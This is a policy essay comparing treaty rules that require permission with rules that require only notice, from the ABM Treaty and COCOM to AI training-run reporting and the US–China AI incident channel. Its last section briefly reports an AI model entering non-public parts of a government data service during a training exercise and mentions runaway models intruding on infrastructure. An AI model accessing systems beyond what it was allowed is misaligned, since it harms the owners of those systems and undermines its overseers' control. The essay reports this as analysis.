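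| Defences based on new physical principles | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Development and testing at fixed sites on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Development and testing in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Deployment | Forbidden without the other side's agreement | Forbidden without the other side's agreement |

The treaty's text gave the broad reading some support. It defines a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in the CIA's archive, argues that if this definition covered future technology, Statement D would have been unnecessary, because the main text would already have banned deploying lasers. It also notes that the treaty prohibits launchers that reload rapidly but does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously. Defenders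 of the narrow reading could answer that "currently" implies that the components might change, and that the ban on space-based defences makes no exception for any technology.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out both sides in a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, the day after McFarlane's appearance. He reported that the negotiating record showed the United States asking for strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviet Union resisting them. The Soviet Union had accepted the limit on deployment only reluctantly. By 1985 each country was defending roughly the position the other had taken in the negotiations.

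Nitze considered the legal question ambiguous and advised against changing the American position. The existing reading of the treaty allowed the planned five-year, $26 billion programme. The United States was also accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and this accusation depended on reading the treaty as a whole. If the United States relied on the wording of a single sentence, the Soviet Union could defend its radar in the same way.

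The new interpretation met objections at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that it would gut the treaty, and that many European allies opposed it. Later that month Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would follow the narrow reading in practice but considered the broad one legally correct.

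That restraint affected actual experiments. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complaining that Delta 181, a space test that engineers had planned as an interception, "is now redesigned to miss." The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Reagan explaining that the narrow interpretation could set SDI back. The dispute also reached his summits with Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021) considers missile defence the main reason the summits at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986 produced no agreements.

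A rule that requires consent before deployment restricts a country developing a weapon much less than one that requires consent before testing. Under the broad reading, the United States could have finished a space laser and then bargained with Soviet leaders over a weapon that worked. Under the narrow reading, it had to seek consent before it knew whether the laser would work.

### Withdrawal from the treaty

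In July 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in law as well as in practice. *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993) reported the letter informing the Senate. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) summarises this reading as a ban on developing and testing mobile and space-based defences, whatever technology they used.

President Clinton later asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could place interceptors in Alaska, but Russia refused. In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, citing both doubts about the technology and the lack of Russian agreement. Statement D did not apply because these were ordinary interceptors, but the United States still needed Russia's consent.

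The administration of George W. Bush was not willing to wait. The Arms Control Association quotes his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, saying in November 2001 that testing would eventually have to proceed in a way "inconsistent with the treaty". *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, an article in the general-audience magazine Russian Life, reports that President Putin had offered in October to permit American tests for a limited time, with Russian observation and some degree of Russian approval. The article gives no source for the offer, which it says Washington found wholly unacceptable. If the report is right, the United States rejected a Russian veto over individual tests even though Russia was prepared to allow some.

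On 13 December 2001, Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and to terrorists, and concluded that it "must develop, test, and deploy" defences. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty in the note, nor did Bush in his speech. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, builders broke ground at a site in Alaska within days.

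In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russia could penetrate missile defences. The veto had held for almost 30 years, while neither country had a defence it badly wanted to build. When the United States did want to build one, withdrawal took six months.

### Exports that an ally could block

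The longest-running veto arrangement among allies concerned trade. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) met in Paris from the beginning of 1950 and eventually had 17 members, which were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc without the committee's consent.

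If a British company had an order from Poland for a listed computer and Britain wanted to allow the sale, Britain asked the committee for an exception. Every member could examine the request, and any one of them could block it by objecting. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States used this power for most of the 1980s to refuse exceptions for significant exports to the Soviet Union. Governments could approve sales of less sensitive goods themselves and report them to the committee.

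COCOM was not based on a treaty, so members could defy it without breaking any law. It restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. In 1957, after failing to persuade Washington to relax the China controls, Britain announced that it would drop the extra restrictions on its own, and several other members followed. Companies could also evade the controls, as the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine did in the early 1980s when it used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union machine tools for making submarine propellers.

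The members accepted the veto partly because each could stop its allies from arming a common enemy and be more confident that a foreign competitor would not take an order it had turned down. The United States also put pressure on them. A 1951 law threatened to end US aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, and European industry later depended on access to American technology. A government could refuse, as Britain showed, but it had to consider what else it might lose.

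COCOM closed in March 1994 because its common enemy had disappeared and its members were unwilling to preserve an American veto over their exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with 33 founding members, including Russia. Its members keep common lists of controlled goods but exchange information instead of asking each other for permission. If one member refuses to license a sale of certain sensitive goods, it tells the others. If another member then approves essentially the same sale within three years, it must report this, normally within 60 days. The sale may still go ahead, because each government alone decides what to export.

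Each Wassenaar member still has a veto over changes to the control lists, because these require consensus. One member can therefore stop the others from adding an item and so keep the common controls weaker, the opposite effect from COCOM's veto, which let one member stop a sale. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have got round the veto by introducing matching national controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment.

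### Reprocessing American fuel

A state that buys nuclear fuel from the United States usually needs American permission to reprocess it after use. American law has required new nuclear cooperation agreements to include this right of consent since 1978, and many older agreements already contained some version of it. The right still applies after the material leaves the United States, so if a Japanese power company burns American-enriched uranium in a reactor in Japan, reprocessing the spent fuel requires American consent.

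In 1977, Japan had a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Tokai. Japanese leaders saw plutonium fuel as a way to depend less on imported energy, but their agreement with the United States required both governments to determine that safeguards at the plant would be effective. President Carter had just turned against reprocessing because India had used separated plutonium in its 1974 nuclear test, so Japan could not fully use the plant. After months of negotiation, the United States let Japan reprocess up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years. Japan later received extensions, but had to keep asking for them.

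A new agreement, in force from July 1988, gave Japan advance consent for 30 years to reprocess American-origin fuel at listed plants without applying each time. The United States could suspend its consent only to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. Japan still legally reprocesses with American permission, but reprocessing may now continue unless the United States intervenes, whereas before 1988 it stopped unless the United States agreed to continue it. The agreement has remained in force since the 30 years ended in 2018, and either side can now end it with six months' notice.

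In the 1960s, Japan received fuel and reactor technology from the United States that it could not easily have obtained elsewhere. By the 1980s it was a major American ally with a large nuclear industry and a long record of compliance. South Korea, another close ally, did not get the advance consent to reprocess that Japan had when it signed its 2015 agreement. The United States had particular reason for caution because South Korea had pursued a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and there was already a nuclear dispute on the peninsula.

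States with other suppliers could refuse more easily. After the 1978 law, the United States asked the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to accept new American consent rights. The Europeans, who had their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, resisted until the mid-1990s, when they accepted a new agreement that included advance consent for their existing reprocessing plants.

### West Germany's arms limits

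The most extensive permission rules in force between allies applied to West Germany. In 1954 the western powers still had occupation rights there. They wanted German troops to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, but France feared a rearmed Germany.

The original plan was a European Defence Community with a common army, which France itself had proposed in 1950. Under the treaty that followed, every member, including France, would have needed authorisation from the community's commission to produce military equipment. The French parliament rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. Deputies had many reasons, including the loss of a national army, so the result can't be attributed to the licensing requirement alone.

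Two months later, in Paris, the governments agreed on limits that fell mainly on Germany. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that his country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It would not make certain other weapons either, including long-range missiles, strategic bombers and submarines above 350 tons. This second list could change only if NATO's supreme commander in Europe, always an American general, recommended the change, the German government requested it, and the council of the new Western European Union approved it by a two-thirds majority. Since the union had seven members, five votes were enough, and France could not block a change alone.

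The council approved one request after another, raising the submarine limit in steps to 1,800 tons by 1973, removing the limits on warships in 1980 and cancelling the last restrictions on conventional weapons in 1984. The ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons remained, and a united Germany confirmed it in 1990.

In return, the occupation ended, West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, and countries with nuclear weapons promised to defend it. West Germany could legally have refused, and its parliament voted on the agreements. But refusing would have prolonged the occupation, so Adenauer had less freedom than a government considering an ordinary treaty.

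The same agreements contained a permission rule for France. If a member that had not renounced nuclear weapons began producing them on the European mainland, the council was to decide by majority vote how many it could keep there. This seemed acceptable in 1954, when France had no bomb. After testing its first bomb in 1960, France never let the council set the size of its arsenal, and its allies did not force it to.

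### What the accepted cases have in common

| What needed permission | Who could say no | What the state received | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs and reprocessing in Agency projects | A majority of the Board | Nuclear material and equipment | By not asking for help |
| Converting a chemical weapons plant | More than a third of the members voting | The use of a plant it would otherwise have to destroy | By destroying the plant |
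| New missile defences | The rival | The same power over the rival | Six months' notice |
| Listed exports to the Soviet bloc | Any COCOM member | Technology, aid and a say over allies' sales | By open defiance |
| Reprocessing American fuel | The United States | Fuel and reactors | By finding another supplier for future fuel |
| Restricted West German weapons | NATO's commander, or three of seven members | Sovereignty and defence by allies | No right to leave for 50 years |

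In all these cases the state received most of its benefit at about the time it accepted the restriction. Japan got its fuel, West Germany got its sovereignty, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences together. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have required the Soviet Union to accept foreign control before the United States gave up its bombs.

The power to refuse usually belonged to allies, or to a body whose refusal could do little damage. The ABM Treaty is the exception, because it gave two rivals the same power to refuse each other. Under the Authority that Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have faced a majority it distrusted and been unable to veto punishment.

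Most of the approvals also covered only a limited part of a state's activity. Having to request permission to convert a factory or reprocess fuel did not give outsiders control over a country's whole defence. The restrictions on West Germany went further, but allied troops were stationed there to protect it. Breadth may explain why the French parliament rejected the Defence Community, even though it was a pact among allies and would have given France immediate control over German rearmament. The pact would also have subjected the French arms industry to the same permits.

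Several of the approval requirements became less burdensome over time. Japan obtained a 30-year consent in place of repeated requests, and the Western European Union removed limits on West Germany as trust in it grew. A state can accept a strict rule more readily if it expects the approver to relax it than if it expects the rule to tighten. The Soviet Union had reason to expect tightening when Baruch proposed to keep revising the list of dangerous activities.

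These conditions come from a few cases, and some governments accepted them from a weak position. West Germany was under occupation and COCOM's early members relied on American aid, so their consent is poor evidence of what a great power would accept. The best evidence is the ABM Treaty, in which each superpower gave the other a veto over weapons that did not yet exist but kept the right to withdraw on six months' notice.

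## Why permission costs more than notice

The United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted to build defences that needed Russia's consent, but it has never had a comparable reason to leave the 1988 agreement that requires notice of missile launches. Having to ask permission limits a state's sovereignty more than having to give notice, mostly because of what other states can do with a request before they answer it.

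### Silence, delay and bargaining

Governments often fail to answer a message for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a staff shortage or a disagreement between departments about the reply. Silence does no harm to a state that has only given notice, but if the state has asked for permission, silence works as a refusal that the other government need not explain.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets rules for shipping, reversed this default. Its new rules become binding once two thirds of members have ratified them, and Hooghe and Marks explain that this became harder as membership grew beyond the original shipping nations. Since 1972 the IMO has routinely presumed that a member has ratified a rule unless the member objects within a set time. A government that opposes a rule can still object, so the change helps only if many of the members that hadn't responded earlier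 were simply not paying attention.

A state that needs permission also has to disclose more than one that gives notice. A state giving notice of a missile test only has to say when and where. If it needed a council's approval, it would have to explain why the test was necessary and answer whatever the members asked. It could not safely withhold an answer, because an unpersuaded council could block the test by doing nothing. If the council refused, the state would have revealed the secrets in its application and still not be allowed to test.

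Delay rarely hurts the people who review an application. If they ask for another month of studies, the applicant bears the burden, but if they approve a test that goes badly wrong, they share the blame. They therefore have good reason to be slow even when they don't want to obstruct.

A state whose consent is necessary can also demand something in return for it. Every NATO member must agree before a new one joins, and Turkey did not approve Sweden's May 2022 application until January 2024. It first demanded that Sweden act against Kurdish militants, and President Erdoğan later linked Turkey's approval to its purchase of American F-16 fighters, a sale Sweden did not control. The US government approved the sale within days of the Turkish ratification. If Sweden had only needed to notify Turkey that it was joining, Turkey could not have used its approval to press for either demand.

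A state that only has to give notice can go ahead despite other members' objections and stay within the agreement. If it needs permission and is refused, it must give up the act, break the rule openly or withdraw, and withdrawal usually frees its rivals from the rule too. Breaking the rule openly may bring little formal penalty. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) observes that international institutions rarely expel states. But it gives other members an excuse to ignore the rule as well.

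### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that an activity is worth 100 to a state and each day of waiting costs it 0.1 in idle staff and equipment, whether or not the activity goes ahead. One day's notice then costs 0.1.

Now suppose that the state needs the consent of five others, who take 60 days to review its request. Each refuses 2% of the time, independently of the rest, and any one refusal is final. The delay costs 60 × 0.1 = 6. The chance that all five agree is

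0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

so the state loses the activity about 9.6% of the time. With an activity worth 100, that is an expected loss of 9.6. The total is 15.6, or 156 times the cost of the notice.

If three of the five must object before the request fails, the chance of refusal is

10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.00008

which is below 0.01%. Nearly all the remaining cost comes from the delay.

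| Rule | Cost of delay | Expected loss from refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day's notice | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sixty days' notice | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Approval, unless three of five object | 6 | Less than 0.01 | About 6 |
| Approval, with a veto for each of five | 6 | 9.6 | 15.6 |

On these assumptions, majority approval costs a state almost exactly as much as a 60-day wait, because the state gives up the decision but expects approval nearly every time. So the extra cost of permission depends heavily on the voting rule and on how likely the other voters are to refuse.

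The table leaves out disclosure and side payments. If each of the five veto holders demanded a favour worth 4 in return for its consent, the applicant would lose another 20 even if none refused. It would still be better off granting the favours than giving up an activity worth 100, and the veto holders would know that.

A right to withdraw limits how much the applicant can lose from a refusal. Suppose the state can leave the treaty after 180 days' notice and then go ahead. If it loses 18 from the extra wait and 30 from giving up the treaty, a refusal leaves it 48 worse off instead of 100, and the expected loss from refusal under individual vetoes falls from 9.6 to 4.6. The right to withdraw doesn't help if the activity would become worthless before the notice period ends, for example within a month.

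### Why rivals do not refuse independently

Governments consult their allies and react to the same crises, so, contrary to the example's assumption, they do not decide independently. If three of the five reviewers always vote together and refuse 2% of the time, the majority rule produces a refusal 2% of the time, over 250 times as often as when all five decide independently. When each reviewer has a veto, voting together makes refusal less likely. If all five always voted the same way, the chance of refusal would fall from 9.6% to 2%.

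The assumption that every state refuses only 2% of requests is even less realistic among rivals, because a rival is most likely to refuse what the applicant most wants. Suppose one of the five states refuses half of all requests while the other four still refuse 2%. If any one state can veto a request, the chance of refusal rises to 54%. If three must object to block it, the chance is still only about 0.1%.

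A majority rule therefore protects a state well against a single enemy, but not against a hostile bloc with three votes. The Soviet Union expected to face a hostile majority under the Baruch Plan, while each COCOM member had to worry about every other member's veto. Governments may disagree over whether a body should decide by majority or unanimity because they have different numbers of allies on it.

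### Evidence from 72 international organisations

If needing permission takes as much sovereignty from states as this account suggests, they should be more willing to let an outside body study, propose and advise than to let it decide against them. They should be least willing to give up the decision on security matters. No dataset measures permission for individual acts across many treaties, but three come close enough to be informative.

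Hooghe and Marks gave each of 72 organisations two scores between zero and one, based on its formal rules in 2010. The delegation score depends on whether the organisation's secretariat may take the initiative in nine areas, such as drafting the budget or proposing policy. The pooling score measures how member states make final decisions in six areas, including policy, the budget and the suspension of members. An organisation scores highest on pooling if a majority can bind all members without ratification, and lowest if decisions must be unanimous.

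The delegation and pooling scores are almost completely uncorrelated (r = 0.02), so governments that trust officials to prepare decisions are not noticeably more willing to let other governments outvote them. The secretariat does not take the final decision on policy, the budget or appointments in any of the 72 organisations. NATO and the OSCE both score 0.28 on delegation and zero on pooling, so each member has kept its veto.

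States give up the veto most readily when the risks are small. In Hooghe and Marks's statistical model, an organisation with a single task typically departs from unanimity in three or four of the six areas, while one that handles 20 policies does so in only one. They attribute this to governments' fear of being outvoted on something that matters at home. In 1965 President de Gaulle brought the European Community to a standstill because he feared majority voting would isolate France on farm policy. By contrast, the intergovernmental body for international rail transport makes even its constitutional decisions by majority, because common standards for trains pose little risk to anyone.

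A larger membership has the opposite effect. An organisation with three to six members typically requires unanimity in every area, while a global one departs from it in at least two or three, since nearly 200 vetoes would make decisions very hard to reach. This result is less secure than the others, because Koremenos and colleagues had also expected each state's control to shrink as membership grew, but the one case study in their project that tested this contradicted it.

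The results fit the view that states lose more sovereignty by giving up a veto than by letting officials advise them. They do not show how much sovereignty a state loses when others can veto its own activities, because a unanimous NATO decision usually concerns what the allies will do together. Unanimity is the strictest rule for a country seeking permission to act alone. The data cover only formal rules in a single year, although *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) later extended the scores to 76 organisations and the years 1950 to 2010.

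### Monitoring, rule-making and punishment

In *The International Authority Database*, Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021) compared what organisations do at each stage of policy. They sampled 34 of 174 organisations and coded more than 1,000 legal documents covering the years up to 2013. For each of seven functions, they scored how free an organisation is from the control of individual members (autonomy) and how far its output restricts what states may do (bindingness). They combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so an organisation with no autonomy scores zero however binding its output is.

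| Function | Average authority, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 0.45 |
| Interpreting rules and settling disputes | 0.37 |
| Making rules | 0.32 |
| Generating knowledge | 0.27 |
| Enforcement | 0.17 |
| Monitoring compliance | 0.14 |
| Evaluating its own work | 0.02 |

In 2010 the average organisation scored 0.27 overall. The three security bodies in the sample, NATO, the OSCE and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, were all in the lowest quarter. This supports the idea that states give up least where their survival may be at stake, but three organisations are weak evidence for it.

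On average, monitoring scores less than half as high as rule-making. It also scores slightly lower than enforcement, which Zürn and colleagues found somewhat surprising. These averages are hard to reconcile with any simple ranking of costs, because if states gave up the least costly authority first, they should let organisations monitor them before letting organisations make rules for them.

Part of the gap may have nothing to do with what states give up. States often do their own monitoring, with satellites or seismic sensors, or rely on each other's reports, as *Information and International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) points out, so they may not need an organisation to do it. The averages also combine very different subjects, from coffee and fisheries to war. A fishing country may accept a common rule on catches but not want inspectors on its boats. Even so, the result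 is a good reason not to assume that states always lose less by being monitored than by being bound by rules. Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections also supports this, because a state that fears attack can lose more from what inspectors see than from a limit on its weapons.

In *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012), Barbara Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from four subject areas in the UN's treaty register. She found formal punishment provisions in 46% of the economic agreements but in only 8 of the 47 security agreements (17%). States seem unwilling to write down who may punish them for cheating on weapons, even though such cheating can be very dangerous.

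Koremenos warned against reading too much into what a treaty omits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no formal punishments, but she argued that its parties understood violators could be punished. Counting written clauses may therefore make security agreements look less punitive than they are. Her earlier work also shows that states give up some control when they need an outside authority. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that they hand more decisions to existing courts and tribunals when cheating is tempting, the future is uncertain, and the parties are numerous and diverse.

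### Do states accept notice because it changes little?

A simpler explanation for the popularity of notice is that it requires states to change almost nothing. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the "depth of cooperation" as how far a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. They argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties are shallow. Koremenos and Raustiala similarly write that governments often negotiate agreements that essentially formalize the status quo.

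This largely explains why states accept launch notices, since a country that announces a test can still hold it as planned. It may also explain why the superpowers accepted Agreed Statement D in 1972, when neither had a laser defence to give up.

But depth alone does not explain why states have accepted some very demanding limits and resisted lighter forms of control. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That was a much deeper change than having to ask permission before each missile test would have been, if permission were nearly always granted. Both governments knew before signing exactly what they would give up, whereas a state that agrees to ask permission does not know what others will refuse it in ten years. This suggests that uncertainty about later decisions is itself a cost to sovereignty.

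### The treaties that nobody signed

All these datasets consist of organisations that states created and treaties they concluded. A government that found a permit scheme intolerable would have refused to sign, and the scheme would not appear in the data. The approval rules that do appear are probably the less intrusive or more rewarding ones, so the data likely understate how much sovereignty states would give up under approval rules in general. Guzman and Landsidle's survey of working institutions has the same weakness.

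Selection also happens before anyone drafts a treaty. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they could not enforce. Scholars who study negotiations will therefore see few cases in which fear of cheating was the main obstacle, even if it kept many other negotiations from starting.

A better test would compare lighter and heavier proposals that the same governments considered at about the same time. The few such pairs on record mostly support the view that states give up more sovereignty by asking permission than by giving notice. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of its atomic plants but refused international licensing, and in 2002 governments adopted the Hague Code's launch notices instead of Russia's far more ambitious control system. These cases are not a random sample,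 however, and the proposals differed in other ways too.

### Harder bargaining over lasting rules

Fearon offers another reason why approval schemes might fail. When states expect an agreement to last, it is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But states also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer, and this can make the agreement harder to reach.

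In his model, two states must choose between two deals before they can start to cooperate. One state would receive x from its preferred deal and y from the other, and the second state's preferences are the reverse. Each waits for the other to give in. In the cases where they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

t = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. With x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected delay is one year. If the states care more about the future and discount it at only 5%, the delay doubles to two years.

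Narrowing the disagreement between the two sides has a larger effect. At the original 10% rate, if the two deals differ by 0.1 instead of 1, the expected delay falls to about a month. Launch notices resemble this case because neither side gains much from one wording over another. The 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union has no expiry date. The two countries signed it about two weeks after Washington suggested taking it out of the larger treaty, although they had already drafted similar clauses. States can evidently negotiate a permanent agreement quickly if they have little to disagree about.

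The founders of an approval body have much more to fight over than the founders of a notice system, because the body's seats and voting rules will affect every later request. Fearon's argument therefore explains part of the cost of permission, alongside the other explanations. A short trial period would be a hard way to separate these explanations, because states would bargain less fiercely over a temporary rule, on his account, but would also give up authority for less time. Fearon also notes that states able to propose many compromises may settle sooner, so his result does not hold in every case.

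Three other factors could add to the difference between permission and notice. States may reject a deal for fear that a partner who gains more from it will later use its extra strength against them, which Fearon regards as a problem of credible commitment. A rival on the review body could stall an application to gain time for its own project. Ratification may also be harder, because Zürn, Binder and Ecker-Ehrhardt find that institutions with high authority face strong contestation. Legislators can argue, like the critics Hathaway (2008) describes, that foreigners are taking over their powers.

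## Reporting AI training runs and computing power

No treaty obliges one government to tell another that an AI training run is about to begin. Existing duties mostly bind companies, which report to their own governments or, in the European Union, to the European Commission. States have one small arrangement between them, a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Researchers have designed far more demanding schemes, in which states would declare their AI chips, account for how companies use them and let others check. All of these are called reporting or declaration, but the information exposed may range from just a date and a number to the finished model, which a rival could copy and run.

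### What companies must tell governments

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will, and must include the information that shows this. The developer may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may continue training the model even if the Commission rejects the arguments or never replies.

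This duty is light, but the Commission also has stronger powers. It can demand documents on the model's design and training data, and it can require access to the model itself, including its source code, to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. It can also order a model off the European market.

The EU's member states have delegated real authority under the Act. A French developer such as Mistral notifies the European Commission, which can change the threshold without ratification by national parliaments, although member governments or the European Parliament can object. A member that wants its authority back has to leave the EU, which normally takes two years. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so member governments keep their authority over those.

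American states have focused on the reporting of accidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The law does not require developers to announce the start of a training run.

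| Rule | Training compute | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | That a model has crossed or will cross the threshold | Two weeks |
| California, from January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Planned and current training, security measures, test results | Every three months, under a rule never completed |

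President Biden's order of October 2023 came closest to a declaration of training runs. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the work, and who held the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No other country had a right to the information, so revoking the order broke no international commitment.

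Little has replaced it at the federal level. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article on the US–China channel, that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledge to find and fix safety problems but need not report them to a regulator. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies, and its internet regulator recently demanded safety tests and traceable models, but several agencies share oversight and none specialises in AI safety.

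A government can announce a missile test because its own forces carry it out. But companies carry out most AI training, so a government can report only what they have told it. An international duty to declare training runs would therefore need a domestic law requiring companies to report them, and the United States, home to many of the leading developers, does not have one.

### Notice while the run is under way

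A long-range missile flies for about half an hour, so a launch notice is useful only if it arrives beforehand. A large training run lasts much longer. Suppose a developer uses 30,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of a chip like Nvidia's H100. Together they perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

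10²⁶ / (1.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

This run crosses the EU threshold on its tenth day. Even if the developer's two weeks to notify the Commission started only then, the Commission would hear of it by day 24, with more than 70 days of training left. In practice the two weeks should start sooner, because a company that has reserved 30,000 chips for three months knows that it will cross the threshold.

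| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 30,000 | 10 days | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 300,000 | 1 day | 10 days |

With 300,000 chips, the same run would finish before the notice arrived if the notice were sent two weeks after the run crossed the threshold. Developers with that many chips tend to train larger models instead of finishing sooner, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would again take 96 days. But a state could use the chips to finish before anyone could react, so a treaty would do better to tie the deadline to the start of the run than to the crossing of a threshold.

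The American order had a similar gap. It covered clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The 30,000 chips in the example, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵, reach less than a third of that, so the owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry calling the talks the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

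Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit later that month. They agreed on a regular dialogue, with its next session due by November, and on a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. (The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.)

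Eight weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash.

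The closest precedent is the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which at least sets a threshold by covering only incidents that could lead to a detonation. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that Washington and Moscow later gave their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers the task of communicating about cyber crises, in 2013. A link built to prevent misunderstanding can also be used to make accusations. According to the same article, President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

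The AI channel takes very little authority from either government, as measured by the five questions about disclosure, timing, refusal, silence and exit. Each government would report an activity after it happened, and no one could refuse an activity or delay it by failing to answer. What the governments must disclose is unsettled. War on the Rocks describes the arrangement as a voluntary measure without enforcement or verification, so either side can presumably stop using it at any time.

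The sender can also benefit, as it does from a launch notice. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government data service during an internal training exercise. If an American model entered a Chinese power grid in the same way, the US government would want the Chinese government to know quickly that this was not an attack. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists both EconoTimes and The Straits Times cite, doubts that either government could currently give the other convincing assurance. A spy agency could break in on purpose and then blame a runaway model. To prove its account, an honest sender might have to hand over logs of the model's actions, and those could reveal how the company builds and protects its systems.

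Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said he expected the talks to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. The result he announced on CNBC the next day concerned only human judgement. Mint quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ, because the second would allow AI to act autonomously in smaller operations.

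VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) repeats Xinhua's looser version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In 2024, by contrast, the two governments stated in writing that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding. The understanding requires no disclosure and creates no body to interpret it, so each government can decide for itself which actions are major and how much a human must do.

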